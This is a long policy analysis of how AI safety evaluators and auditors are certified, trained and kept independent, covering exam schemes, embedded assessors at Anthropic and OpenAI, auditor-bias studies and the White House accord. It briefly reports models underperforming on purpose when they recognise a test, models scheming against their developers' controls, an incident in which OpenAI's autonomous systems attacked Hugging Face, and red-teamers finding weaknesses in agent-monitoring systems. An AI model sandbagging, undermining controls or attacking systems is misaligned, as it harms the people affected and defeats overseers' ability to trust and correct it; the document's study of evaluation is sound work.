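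Candidates can qualify for EC-Council's exam by showing two years' work in information security or by attending official EC-Council training. A newcomer who has taken an equally good course elsewhere meets neither condition, and the easier way to qualify is to take EC-Council's course. EC-Council warns that no mode of training gives a student an advantage, and asks students to report partners who claim otherwise. But that warning applies only to the different ways of taking a course, not to the advantage of taking EC-Council's course at all.

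ISACA and the IAPP have fewer difficulties with clause 5.2. The IAPP sets no prerequisites for its AI credential, according to Training Camp's *What Is AIGP?*, and describes all its exams as "stand-alone assessments". But it started selling training for the credential in 2023, before the exam existed, so an accreditor would want evidence that the exam's content came from a study of the job and not from the earlier course.

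ISACA requires no course, but candidates must hold an active CISA, its main credential for information systems auditors, or have both an accepted qualification in accounting or internal auditing and a role in IT audit or advice. This prerequisite is sensible for a specialist audit credential, but it would exclude many evaluators even if the exam were fully independent of trainers, because someone can spend years testing AI models without ever qualifying as an auditor.

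#### Experience and the employer's word

Both lead auditor credentials require experience as well as an exam, and the candidate's employer may supply much of the evidence of that experience. TRECCERT asks for five years of general work experience, two of them in the specific field, and at least 400 hours of audit work, though a degree can replace one or two of the general years. Colleagues or managers fill in a form to confirm the experience, and TRECCERT may contact them or ask for audit logs. PECB requires 300 hours of audit work, five years of professional experience with two in AI management, and two professional references.

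PECB counts internal audits towards the 300 hours, so an employee of an AI developer could earn them all by auditing her own company, with two colleagues as her references. Part of the evidence for certifying her would then come from her employer, although the exam itself would not be compromised. Her experience would also give no evidence that she could audit a developer she doesn't work for. TRECCERT also defines audit work broadly. Its definition includes developing training programmes, so someone who teaches auditing could count some of that work towards becoming an auditor.

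### Which credentials have accreditation

Accreditors approve particular credentials, so a certification body can be accredited while its newest credential is not. ANAB's *Certificate of Accreditation* for EC-Council, valid until 1 March 2027, lists eight credentials, including Certified Ethical Hacker, which ANAB accredited in 2012. It does not list COASP, which is unsurprising because the exam is still in beta and EC-Council has few results to show ANAB.

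The IAPP's AI Governance Professional credential is also missing from the IAPP's lists of accredited credentials. Its *ANAB Accreditation* page lists four, all in privacy, and another IAPP page lists the same four. The IAPP has explained that two of its smallest privacy credentials lacked the test data to seek accreditation, but it gives no such reason for the AI credential, which has had an exam since 2024.

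PECB holds accreditation under ISO/IEC 17024 from IAS and from the British and Korean accreditation services, but the handbook does not specify whether these accreditations cover the ISO/IEC 42001 credential. ANAB also accredits PECB, but only for its certificate programmes, under the separate ASTM standard. A buyer who saw ANAB's name beside PECB's could easily mistake it for approval of the lead auditor exam.

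TRECCERT is the exception. In 2026 it announced that ANAB had accredited its ISO/IEC 42001 credentials for lead auditors and for lead implementers, who help companies set up an AI management system. TRECCERT said these were the first credentials for this standard to be accredited by any national accreditation body. Vijay Krishna of ANAB confirmed the accreditation in the same announcement. TRECCERT says ANAB checks, among other things, for a valid job analysis and an impartial certification process, but it does not describe the controls that separate its exam from its course.

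The accreditation documents from PECB, EC-Council and the IAPP cite the 2012 edition of the standard, which bars people from examining their own trainees for two years. This rule makes little difference to multiple-choice exams, but it would matter for a practical red-teaming exam in which experts mark written findings.

ISACA, IEEE, ForHumanity and OffSec name no accreditor for the credentials discussed here. Their exams may still be good, but clients have to rely on each issuer's own account of how it separates teaching from examining.

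### Credentials from AI developers

AI developers have also started to certify people, but these credentials cover the use of their products. Anthropic's *Four role-based certifications for the people who put Claude to work* describes a programme for consultants and engineers who build systems with Claude, its AI model. Anthropic's own Applied AI team helped design the exams, and the company describes a certification as "validated capability, rather than course attendance". By mid-2026 the programme had certified more than 36,000 consultants at over 1,300 organisations, according to Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Launches 4 Role-Based Certifications And Partners With Pearson On Verified Assessment*.

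The programme has some features of an independent exam. The testing company Pearson delivers it, proctors check each candidate's identity, and outsiders can teach the material. For example, freeCodeCamp's *Claude Certified Architect Foundations* introduces a preparation course on YouTube. But the FAQ for the first exam, Anthropic's *Claude Certified Architect*, listed completing at least all the 200-level courses in Anthropic's catalogue as a prerequisite. That would make the developer's own training compulsory. Anthropic may have relaxed the requirement for later exams.

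Access also depended on business ties. According to the FAQ, candidates had to log in with an email address linked to a firm in Anthropic's partner network. The exam for architects has cost $125 since 30 June 2026, but staff of Anthropic's higher-ranked partners pay half. An accreditor applying ISO/IEC 17024 would probably ask whether limiting the exam to partners was an undue restriction. The restriction makes commercial sense for a programme meant to show customers which consultants can build with Claude.

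OpenAI's plan relies more openly on courses. It piloted a course called AI Foundations with employers such as Walmart and John Deere, and learners work towards a full OpenAI Certification by taking more courses and completing a project. The testing organisation ETS is helping with the quality of the assessment, but a credential earned course by course is closer to a certificate programme than to certification. The credential is also meant to show that people can use AI at work.

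Neither programme certifies anyone to assess a model. The advanced Claude exam for architects includes "evaluation", but for large business deployments, where a team might check that an agent handles customer orders correctly. Some of the same technical knowledge would help an evaluator, such as how an agent plans its steps and uses tools. But she would also need to know how to find abilities that the developer has missed or would prefer not to publicise, and a credential in building with the product is no evidence of that skill.

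### What the exams leave out

Frontier safety evaluators have to design tests for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out a serious cyberattack without human help, and interpret the results. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the test was badly built, or that the model recognised the test and underperformed on purpose. None of these issuers' published exam outlines or syllabuses lists this work as a topic.

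The lead auditor exams have the least to do with testing models. More than a third of TRECCERT's exam is about carrying out an audit, reporting on it and following it up, and another quarter covers the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001. In a sample scenario from PECB, auditors tell a company their preliminary conclusions in conversation, and the candidate has to decide whether this was correct or whether, for example, they should have put the conclusions in writing. An AI safety auditor needs this knowledge to collect evidence, sample records and report findings properly. But she could pass without ever having tested a model, and a company's management system could meet every requirement even if its newest model had a dangerous ability that nobody had found.

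ISACA's exam gets somewhat closer. According to ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?*, 46% of it covers AI operations, which include testing techniques and threats specific to AI. That is about 41 questions across seven topics, so perhaps six concern testing if ISACA divides the questions evenly. The listed skills include checking that models are "aligned to business objectives, policies, and procedures". A bank could reasonably want its auditor to check this, but it is different from checking whether a model would deceive the person testing it.

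IEEE and ForHumanity concentrate on ethics and legal compliance. IEEE's criteria cover accountability, transparency, privacy and algorithmic bias. ForHumanity's cybersecurity scheme uses what it calls "binary, auditable criteria", which an auditor can mark yes or no. Such criteria work well for checking whether a company has appointed somebody to run AI security, but they would be hard to write for judging whether a model has hidden an ability, because the auditor can often give only a probability and the reasons for it.

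The red-teaming exams test practical skill most directly. OffSec's candidates spend 24 hours breaking into a simulated company that uses AI, then document the weaknesses they found. The syllabus (OffSec, 2026) covers attacks on AI agents, on the data that AI systems retrieve and on the infrastructure that runs them. Frontier evaluators use some of these skills, particularly when getting a model to ignore its instructions. But OffSec's exam tests whether a candidate can compromise a system that contains AI, whereas an evaluator may need to find out how much harm the model itself could do or help someone else do, even in a secure system.

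Whether a credential meets the training rule doesn't determine how relevant it is to the job. Candidates can take TRECCERT's accredited exam without any course, but its lead auditor credential gives a client no evidence that the holder can test a model for dangerous abilities. OffSec's exam provides better evidence of hands-on skill, even though candidates have to buy OffSec's course to take it.

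## Evaluators who learned their work at AI developers

No existing credential tests the full work of a frontier evaluator, so people learn it on the job. Some of them learned it at the developers they now assess. Public sources name several such people, but nobody appears to have counted how many evaluators trained at a developer.

### Former staff, fellows and paid red-teamers

The best-documented route from AI developer to evaluator is a change of employer. METR, a non-profit that evaluates the most advanced AI models, started as a project inside the Alignment Research Center and became a separate organisation at the end of 2023, according to its list of updates. Paul Christiano, who founded the Center, and Beth Barnes, who founded METR, had both worked on AI safety at OpenAI. People still make this move. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that an Anthropic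 employee had recently left to work at METR.

Government institutes have recruited from developers too. Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024, and Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of its British counterpart. Miles Brundage, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes outside audits of developers.

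These are founders and senior figures, whose careers are easy to trace, and they may not be typical. Marius Hobbhahn heads Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against the people who build them, and he came from a doctorate in machine learning rather than from a developer. Evaluation organisations name many of their staff online, so somebody could use their career histories to count how many came from developers.

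Someone can also work at a developer without learning evaluation there, and evaluators have invented some of the field's methods themselves. OpenAI says that in its independent testing, which began with GPT-4, "outside teams apply their own methods". One of the tests it cites for GPT-5 uses a method from the evaluator METR that measures how long a task a model can complete.

Fellowships involve more deliberate teaching. Anthropic's Fellows Program pays people from outside the company to do safety research with its researchers as mentors. A fellow who later joins an evaluation organisation may bring useful skills and her mentor's opinions about which dangers matter. There seems to be no public figure for how many fellows have done this.

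Paid red-teaming involves less training. OpenAI set up a network of outside red-teamers in 2023, and reported that more than 100 external red-teamers worked on GPT-4o, a model it released in 2024. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2024), by Lama Ahmad and colleagues at the company, explains that OpenAI chooses the participants, decides which version of the model they see, and gives them instructions and a format for recording what they find. Someone whose whole experience came from these campaigns might have looked only for the kinds of failure that the developer asked about.

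### Learning while embedded

Since autumn 2026, evaluators have also been learning by working inside AI developers without joining their staff. These embedded evaluators see some of what employees see. Anthropic and OpenAI both started such arrangements after signing a voluntary accord with the White House.

Anthropic went further on access in October, when it began giving METR what *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) calls "employee-like access". Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish. The stated aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a developer's systems and the developer's own. Embedding is therefore meant to teach evaluators about the company, and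 much of what they learn will come from the company itself, whatever jobs they held before.

OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as embedded assessors on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce is a non-profit research laboratory, and Goodfire is a company that studies the internal workings of models. Apollo Research describes its assignment in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce describes its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms for all four in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

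| Assessor | Developer | Assignment | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risk assessments by a team of six | Anthropic can redact non-public information |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Red-teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards | Anthropic pays for the work |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months, studying whether models undermine their developer's controls | Restrictions on publishing what employees say |
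| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests | No published results on internal-only models |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers that run alone |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analysis of model internals during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its pilot does not offer this. Its staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can read the models' unedited reasoning. They will review selected tests and many transcripts. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it.

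Contact with employees is limited too. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

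These limits affect what evaluators learn as well as what they find. If a developer selects the documents and people available to an evaluator, she may gain a detailed but partial understanding of the developer's safety work. For example, she might know every approved test but never hear about one that a worried engineer wanted to run. As a partial remedy, Transluce will publicly report which access requests OpenAI approved or declined.

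#### What embedded evaluators may publish

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from Apollo's two planned reports, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something based on a conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report but must show it to OpenAI before release. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version.

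METR's work at Anthropic shows how much evidence such terms can keep from the public. In November, Anthropic published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed what it could and could not discuss, and added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

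Readers of that assessment have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they cannot see. If METR had published everything, other experts could have noticed if it interpreted the evidence too leniently. The redactions may well be justified, but they make the evaluators' ties to the company matter more.

### Which ties an independent exam can deal with

The ties between evaluators and developers differ in kind, and exam independence helps with very few of them.

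| Tie | Example | Does an independent exam help? | What else could deal with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past instruction | A fellowship or a developer's briefing for red-teamers | Yes, by testing skills that the developer did not teach | Colleagues who learned elsewhere |
| Past employment | The Anthropic employee who moved to METR | Only with gaps in what the job taught | A waiting period, or work on another developer |
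| Present pay | Anthropic's payments to Accenture | No | Pooled or government funding |
| Equity | Shares that a former employee keeps | No | Selling them, or staying off the assessment |
| Hope of a future job | An evaluator who wants to join the company she assesses | No | A period after the assessment in which she may not take a job there |
| Family and friends | An evaluator married to a director of the company | No | Disclosure, and a replacement where the tie is close |

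An evaluator trained at a developer can have gaps in her skills even if she feels no loyalty to it. If nobody there taught her to check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, she could miss this for years at every company she assessed. An exam based on a job analysis could expose the gap, but perhaps not if everyone who wrote it came from the same developer.

Working at an AI developer teaches evaluators their job, but it also creates ties to the company. A former employee may still own shares, be friends with her old manager, and have helped build the safeguards she now has to judge.

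#### Pay and dependence

Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Its agreement with Accenture, a consulting firm, shows how hard it is to avoid such dependence. Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work and that Anthropic considers pooled or government funding better.

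Accenture would hardly depend on this money. Even if all of Anthropic's billion went to the firm, it would average $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue of nearly $70 billion in its 2025 financial year. But Faculty, the specialist business inside Accenture that leads the work, is far smaller and could come to rely on the money. Accenture and Anthropic also announced in December 2025 that about 30,000 Accenture staff would train on Claude so that they could help clients use it. People trained to use Claude can still evaluate it, but a firm that sells services built on a model has a commercial reason to want favorable findings about it.

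METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers, and in August it reported about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months. It still needs developers to give it access. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. An evaluator whose research depends on access risks losing it by annoying the company, even if the company pays no fee. Transluce is in a similar position. It accepts no payment for its pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff who take part.

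The prospect of a future tie can affect a whole organisation. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Its refusal counts in its favour. But the offer was many times what most evaluators could hope to earn from assessments, and another small firm might write its findings with the possibility of such an offer in mind.

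#### Personal ties

Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He argues that METR's staff would fail the independence tests that apply to accountants. METR volunteered this information, which lets readers judge the problem for themselves but does not remove it.

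A closer tie came up after METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR's spokesperson told Curi that he joined after the investigation had ended. On that timeline, he was not on the board while she was investigating, but his position would matter for any later assignment she took at OpenAI. The concern is her tie to the company rather than her competence, so no exam would address it.

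### The two-year gap in ISO/IEC 17021-1

The two-year gap between consulting for a company and assessing its management system comes from ISO/IEC 17021-1, the international standard for bodies that certify such systems. Consultancy to a company from a body that has a relationship with the certification body is a significant threat to impartiality under clause 5.2.7, which describes waiting at least two years after the consultancy ends as "a recognized mitigation". A similar clause covers individual auditors.

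The word "recognized" allows for other safeguards. European Accreditation's *Question 33.1 Impartiality* (2017) concerns a national accreditation body that had been accepting them. The certification bodies it supervised employed contract auditors, most of whom also worked as consultants. The accreditation body let these certification bodies certify a consultant's clients as long as a different auditor did the work, the relationship was open and the committee on impartiality knew about it. It argued that clause 5.2.7 applied only to "a body" and not to individuals, and that two years was in any case only one possible mitigation.

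European Accreditation rejected the first argument for anyone who has their own consultancy company, because such a person counts as a body. On the second argument, it required the two-year rule "or a similar mitigation", so a certification body can replace the two years only with something comparable. The ruling would apply to a freelance red-teamer who advised an AI developer on its safeguards through her own company.

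Tailored training counts as consultancy, but general teaching about management systems does not. By analogy, an evaluator who taught an open course on red-teaming could assess a developer whose staff attended it, but an evaluator who had spent a week redesigning that developer's tests would have to wait before assessing the developer.

These two-year clauses cover people who advised the company, while the worry in AI is mostly about people who worked for it. The problem can be the same, because an engineer who built a safeguard and an adviser who recommended it would both be reviewing their own work if they later evaluated it. ISO/IEC 17021-1 lists such self-review as a threat to impartiality. A certification body would have to address this threat with a former employee as part of its general duty of impartiality, even where no fixed waiting period applied.

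Apollo's work at OpenAI is a borderline case. Before the pilot, the two organisations jointly tested a training method that OpenAI had designed to stop models from scheming. Apollo will now assess whether OpenAI's training encourages models to undermine their controls. The earlier work differs considerably from consultancy, because Apollo stress-tested the method rather than only advising on it, and the results are public. But if Apollo now found that the method had failed, it might have to revise its own conclusions. Goodfire's case is clearer, since OpenAI's researchers will use its findings to improve their models. If Goodfire later assessed the safety of those models, it would partly be judging its own advice.

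ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to bodies that certify developers' AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001, but not to METR, Apollo or anyone else who evaluates models. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessment include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, so at least one developer has adopted similar safeguards by agreement.

Under a two-year wait, a red-teamer who left a developer in June 2027 could not assess that developer until June 2029. By then the developer would probably have replaced every model and many of the tests that she knew. The wait would weaken her ties to the developer, but it would also make much of her inside knowledge out of date. It would not remove the conflict of interest created by any shares she still owned.

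### Do ties bias assessors?

The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment there with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. The researchers took 473 plants and randomly put about half of them under a different system, which changed several things together:

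- the researchers assigned auditors at random, so plants could not choose them;
- auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool;
- other technicians repeated some of the readings to check them;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the normal system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, when the true figure was 59%. They often gave readings just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

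Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and the difference held when the researchers compared those auditors' reports under each. These auditors knew how to measure pollution, and they reported it accurately when the plant no longer chose or paid them and somebody might check. A better exam would not have changed their reports under the old system.

OpenAI offers its outside assessors money or subsidised computing and never ties it to favourable results, according to Stan Ventures, a marketing company that summarised its policy. That rule is sensible, but a plant in Gujarat could influence its auditor without paying by result, because it could hire a different one the next year. Developers now choose their evaluators in a similar way. However, METR and Transluce publish under their own names and have reputations to protect, which may make them harder to sway than a local auditor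 whose reports few people read.

*Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), by Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia, examines how the hope of a future job affects credit ratings. The researchers studied analysts who left credit-rating agencies to work for a company they had rated. For each company, they compared the analyst's rating with another agency's and looked at how the gap changed before the analyst left. The analysts gave inflated ratings to their future employers. The researchers found no sign that the analysts did the same for the other companies they rated, so general leniency does not explain the inflated ratings.

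The comparison with a second agency rules out that the companies had just become safer, but it is weaker evidence of motive. An analyst might have honestly thought highly of a company, rated it accordingly and then wanted to work there. Either way, the error is the same for someone relying on the rating. Evaluators face a similar temptation whenever the companies they assess are also the most attractive employers in their field.

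Neither study isolates the effect of training. The Gujarat researchers changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors, but left the auditors' education as it was. The rating study followed people who later joined a new employer, not people who had left one that trained them. The studies give good reason to worry about pay, selection and career hopes, but they are not evidence that someone who learned evaluation at OpenAI will be lenient towards OpenAI.

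AI evaluation would allow a more direct test. Researchers could plant known flaws in a model, then ask the developer's former red-teamers and equally experienced outsiders to find them and grade their severity. If the former staff missed more flaws, the likely cause would be a gap in what they had learned. If they found just as many but graded them as less serious, that would suggest leniency. The test would be less realistic if everyone knew the developer had nothing at stake.

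### The case for insiders

People who have worked at an AI developer often know where an evaluator should look. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that developers' staff are well suited to evaluating what models can do. The companies have an interest in saying so, but the argument is plausible. Someone who has run safety tests under a launch deadline knows which checks people skip and which logs show that they were skipped. This knowledge helps when evaluators must request each document, as Transluce's staff do, because it is hard to ask for a record you don't know exists.

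Von Arx says of interviewing employees, "They help you find your blind spots." A former employee can point out some of these blind spots before the first interview. She may also notice when an official description of a safeguard leaves out how staff get round it.

Access can replace some of this experience. METR reported in March 2026 that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, where one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also found new weaknesses in three weeks. None of them worked for the developer they were testing. They had skill and permission to look closely, and a developer can grant that permission to someone it has never employed.

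Excluding everyone who has worked at a developer would shrink an already small pool of experts, and it is not strictly necessary. Former staff could instead evaluate other companies' models. A red-teamer who left OpenAI last month could start on Anthropic's models at once, and most of what she knows about how developers test their models would still apply. She would have to sell her OpenAI shares first, because they would give her a reason to be harsh on a competitor.

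## The White House accord and other rules that call for outside assessors

The embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI work on terms they agreed with each company. On 29 September 2026, six companies made a broader promise of outside scrutiny when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI in general. The accord does not mention a credential for auditors, though it could have created demand for one, because a company that has promised to bring in an outside auditor needs some way to judge who is competent.

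### What the companies signed

The signatories are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon are not among them. The fullest account of the two-page text is webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). It describes "four layers of controls and audits" that each company must put in place:

1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from accessing technical systems in unintended ways;
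2. an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended;
4. an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from everyone in the other three layers.

Under the accord, the outside assessor has to check only whether a developer's controls operate as intended. Nobody outside the company has to judge whether the controls are good enough, although an ambitious assessor might do so anyway. Suppose a developer's filter is meant to block requests for help with chemical weapons, and it blocks every request on the developer's list. An auditor could truthfully report that the filter operates as intended, even if the list leaves out the most dangerous requests.

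The phrase "auditor or evaluator" also lets a company meet the third layer with either of two different occupations. An auditor would check records and procedures, while an evaluator would attack the filter and see what got through.

The accord has no legal force. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding and told reporters AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the administration's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories did accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, so the companies under audit could define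 who counts as a qualified auditor. A certification scheme written this way would have trouble meeting ISO/IEC 17024, which does not allow one interest to predominate in a scheme's design.

### Auditors by the end of December

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed. By 31 December 2026 each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" for the independent board committee to have met to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

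The auditors will therefore arrive up to a month before the standards they are supposed to use. This could help, because an experienced auditor might notice that a draft standard is too vague to check. But if she rewrites the draft, she will later audit against her own work, the same self-review problem that assessors of management systems already face.

The White House's wording also differs from the accord's. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, which carries a Reuters report, quotes the White House as saying that each company will "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". This leaves out the word "independent", which the accord still contains, and adds "hire", which suggests payment. METR takes no money from frontier developers and Transluce accepts no fee for its pilot at OpenAI, so on a strict reading no company has hired either of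 them. It would be perverse to exclude an assessor for refusing payment, and the White House probably didn't mean to.

The companies had 28 days between the meeting and the deadline, far too few for a new certification body to write an exam and collect the results that ANAB requires. So the six companies will have to judge the competence of the assessors they choose this month from reputation, past work and interviews.

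### Desai's criticism

Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that assesses companies' cybersecurity and their management of AI. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) welcomed the accord but objected that it calls for independent assessments without defining who may conduct them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality, and a customer would not know which to trust.

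The article discloses that Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so Desai has a commercial interest. If the signatories agreed to use only accredited assessors, firms that are already accredited would gain work. But her description of the accord is accurate and easy to check against the four layers.

She gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls and then issues a favourable report on them. The accord does not rule this out. Customers might also take a good report on a few safeguards as approval of the whole system. She proposes minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins, and independent review of the assessors' quality. She treats accreditation as an additional check "where appropriate".

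Desai distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them, from assurance professionals, who know how to examine governance and evidence. She argues that neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess every aspect of an AI system. This is a fair criticism of both the evaluators and her own industry. Existing lead auditor exams support it, since people can pass them without testing a model.

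Neither the signatories nor the government appears to have answered her publicly. The December announcement specified when the companies must have an auditor but not who may serve as one. Anthropic and OpenAI have their own conflict-of-interest policies, but the other signatories don't have to adopt them.

Leaving the terms open at first has some merit. If the accord had required a recognised audit qualification, large accounting and security firms would have met it easily, while the small research groups that invented many of the tests might not have. Desai herself warns that an expensive process would shut out smaller developers. But the accord sets no deadline for defining the terms.

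### The EU's code of practice

European rules are more specific. The European Commission published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the code gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

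The safety chapter covers the most capable models, those that the Act treats as posing systemic risk. Developers must test such a model themselves and also have independent external evaluators test it. A developer can skip the external evaluation in two main cases. The first is when the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The second is when the developer searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not find anyone suitable. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

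Under the code, suitable evaluators need significant expertise in the risk concerned, skill and experience in testing models, and proper information security. For evaluation teams generally, the code suggests signs of expertise such as holding a relevant doctorate, having designed a widely used evaluation method, or having three years' professional experience in the field. It doesn't call for an exam or a certificate.

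Under the code, an independent evaluator does not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management, and reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control. This definition goes much further than the accord. It would exclude a consultancy that relied on one developer's fees for its income. It would probably not exclude a former employee who left last month and sold her shares, because she no longer depends on the company and the code sets no waiting period.

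The second exception makes qualifications unexpectedly important, because a developer that sets its requirements very high may find that nobody meets them and can then rely on its own tests. If fifty people held a respected certification for evaluators, the developer would find it harder to claim that no qualified person was available.

### Britain's plan for a profession

Britain has given the most thought to certifying individuals. In September 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap. "Assurance" here means audits, tests and other ways of checking AI systems. The department considered three ways to raise quality: certifying or registering the people who do the work, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting the organisations that employ them. It favoured starting with the people, largely because the other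 two options need technical standards that the field has not yet agreed on.

The roadmap planned for a consortium, including professional bodies and organisations that work on standards, to write a voluntary code of ethics, then describe the skills that assurance work requires and the information that assessors need from developers. A certification or registration scheme might follow, but the roadmap did not propose an exam straight away. Because it is a policy paper, it does not require developers to use assessors or assessors to join a scheme.

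The order of work is sensible, because describing the skills would be a first step towards the job analysis that a certification exam needs. The roadmap is weaker on independence. It covers third-party assurance, in which the assessor is separate from the company, but it does not set a test for when a past job or a shareholding makes someone unsuitable. Such a test would fit naturally in the code of ethics.

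A British scheme could also have to follow the training rule sooner than its planners expect, because professional bodies often teach courses as well as set exams. If one of them ran the certification and sought UKAS accreditation, it would have to separate its teaching from its exam under clause 5.2 of ISO/IEC 17024.

### American state and city rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies most fully to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a safety framework, which must describe its use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also disclose how involved outside evaluators were.

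These duties only require disclosure, so a developer that used no outside evaluator could apparently comply by reporting that fact. SB 53 doesn't define a qualified or independent evaluator, so a company could list a former employee's one-person consultancy next to a government institute, and readers would have to work out the difference.

An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by requiring developers of the largest models to retain a third-party auditor every year from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Even that bill left most of the detail about auditors to best practice and later regulations.

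New York City's rules on software that helps employers choose staff show that a definition of independence can be short. The rules, which the city has enforced since July 2023, require a yearly bias audit by an independent auditor. Someone is not independent if she has ever helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, or if during the audit she works for the employer or the vendor or has a financial interest in either. The bar on people who worked on the tool never expires, but an engineer who spent five years on the vendor's other products could audit this one the day after she resigned. The rules set no qualifications for auditors, so an independent but incompetent auditor could do the audit.

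### Proposals for frontier auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), published eight months before the accord, is the most detailed proposal for the work the accord describes. It defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor would have deep access to the company's private information, such as the inner workings of its models and records of how it makes decisions, and could interview staff.

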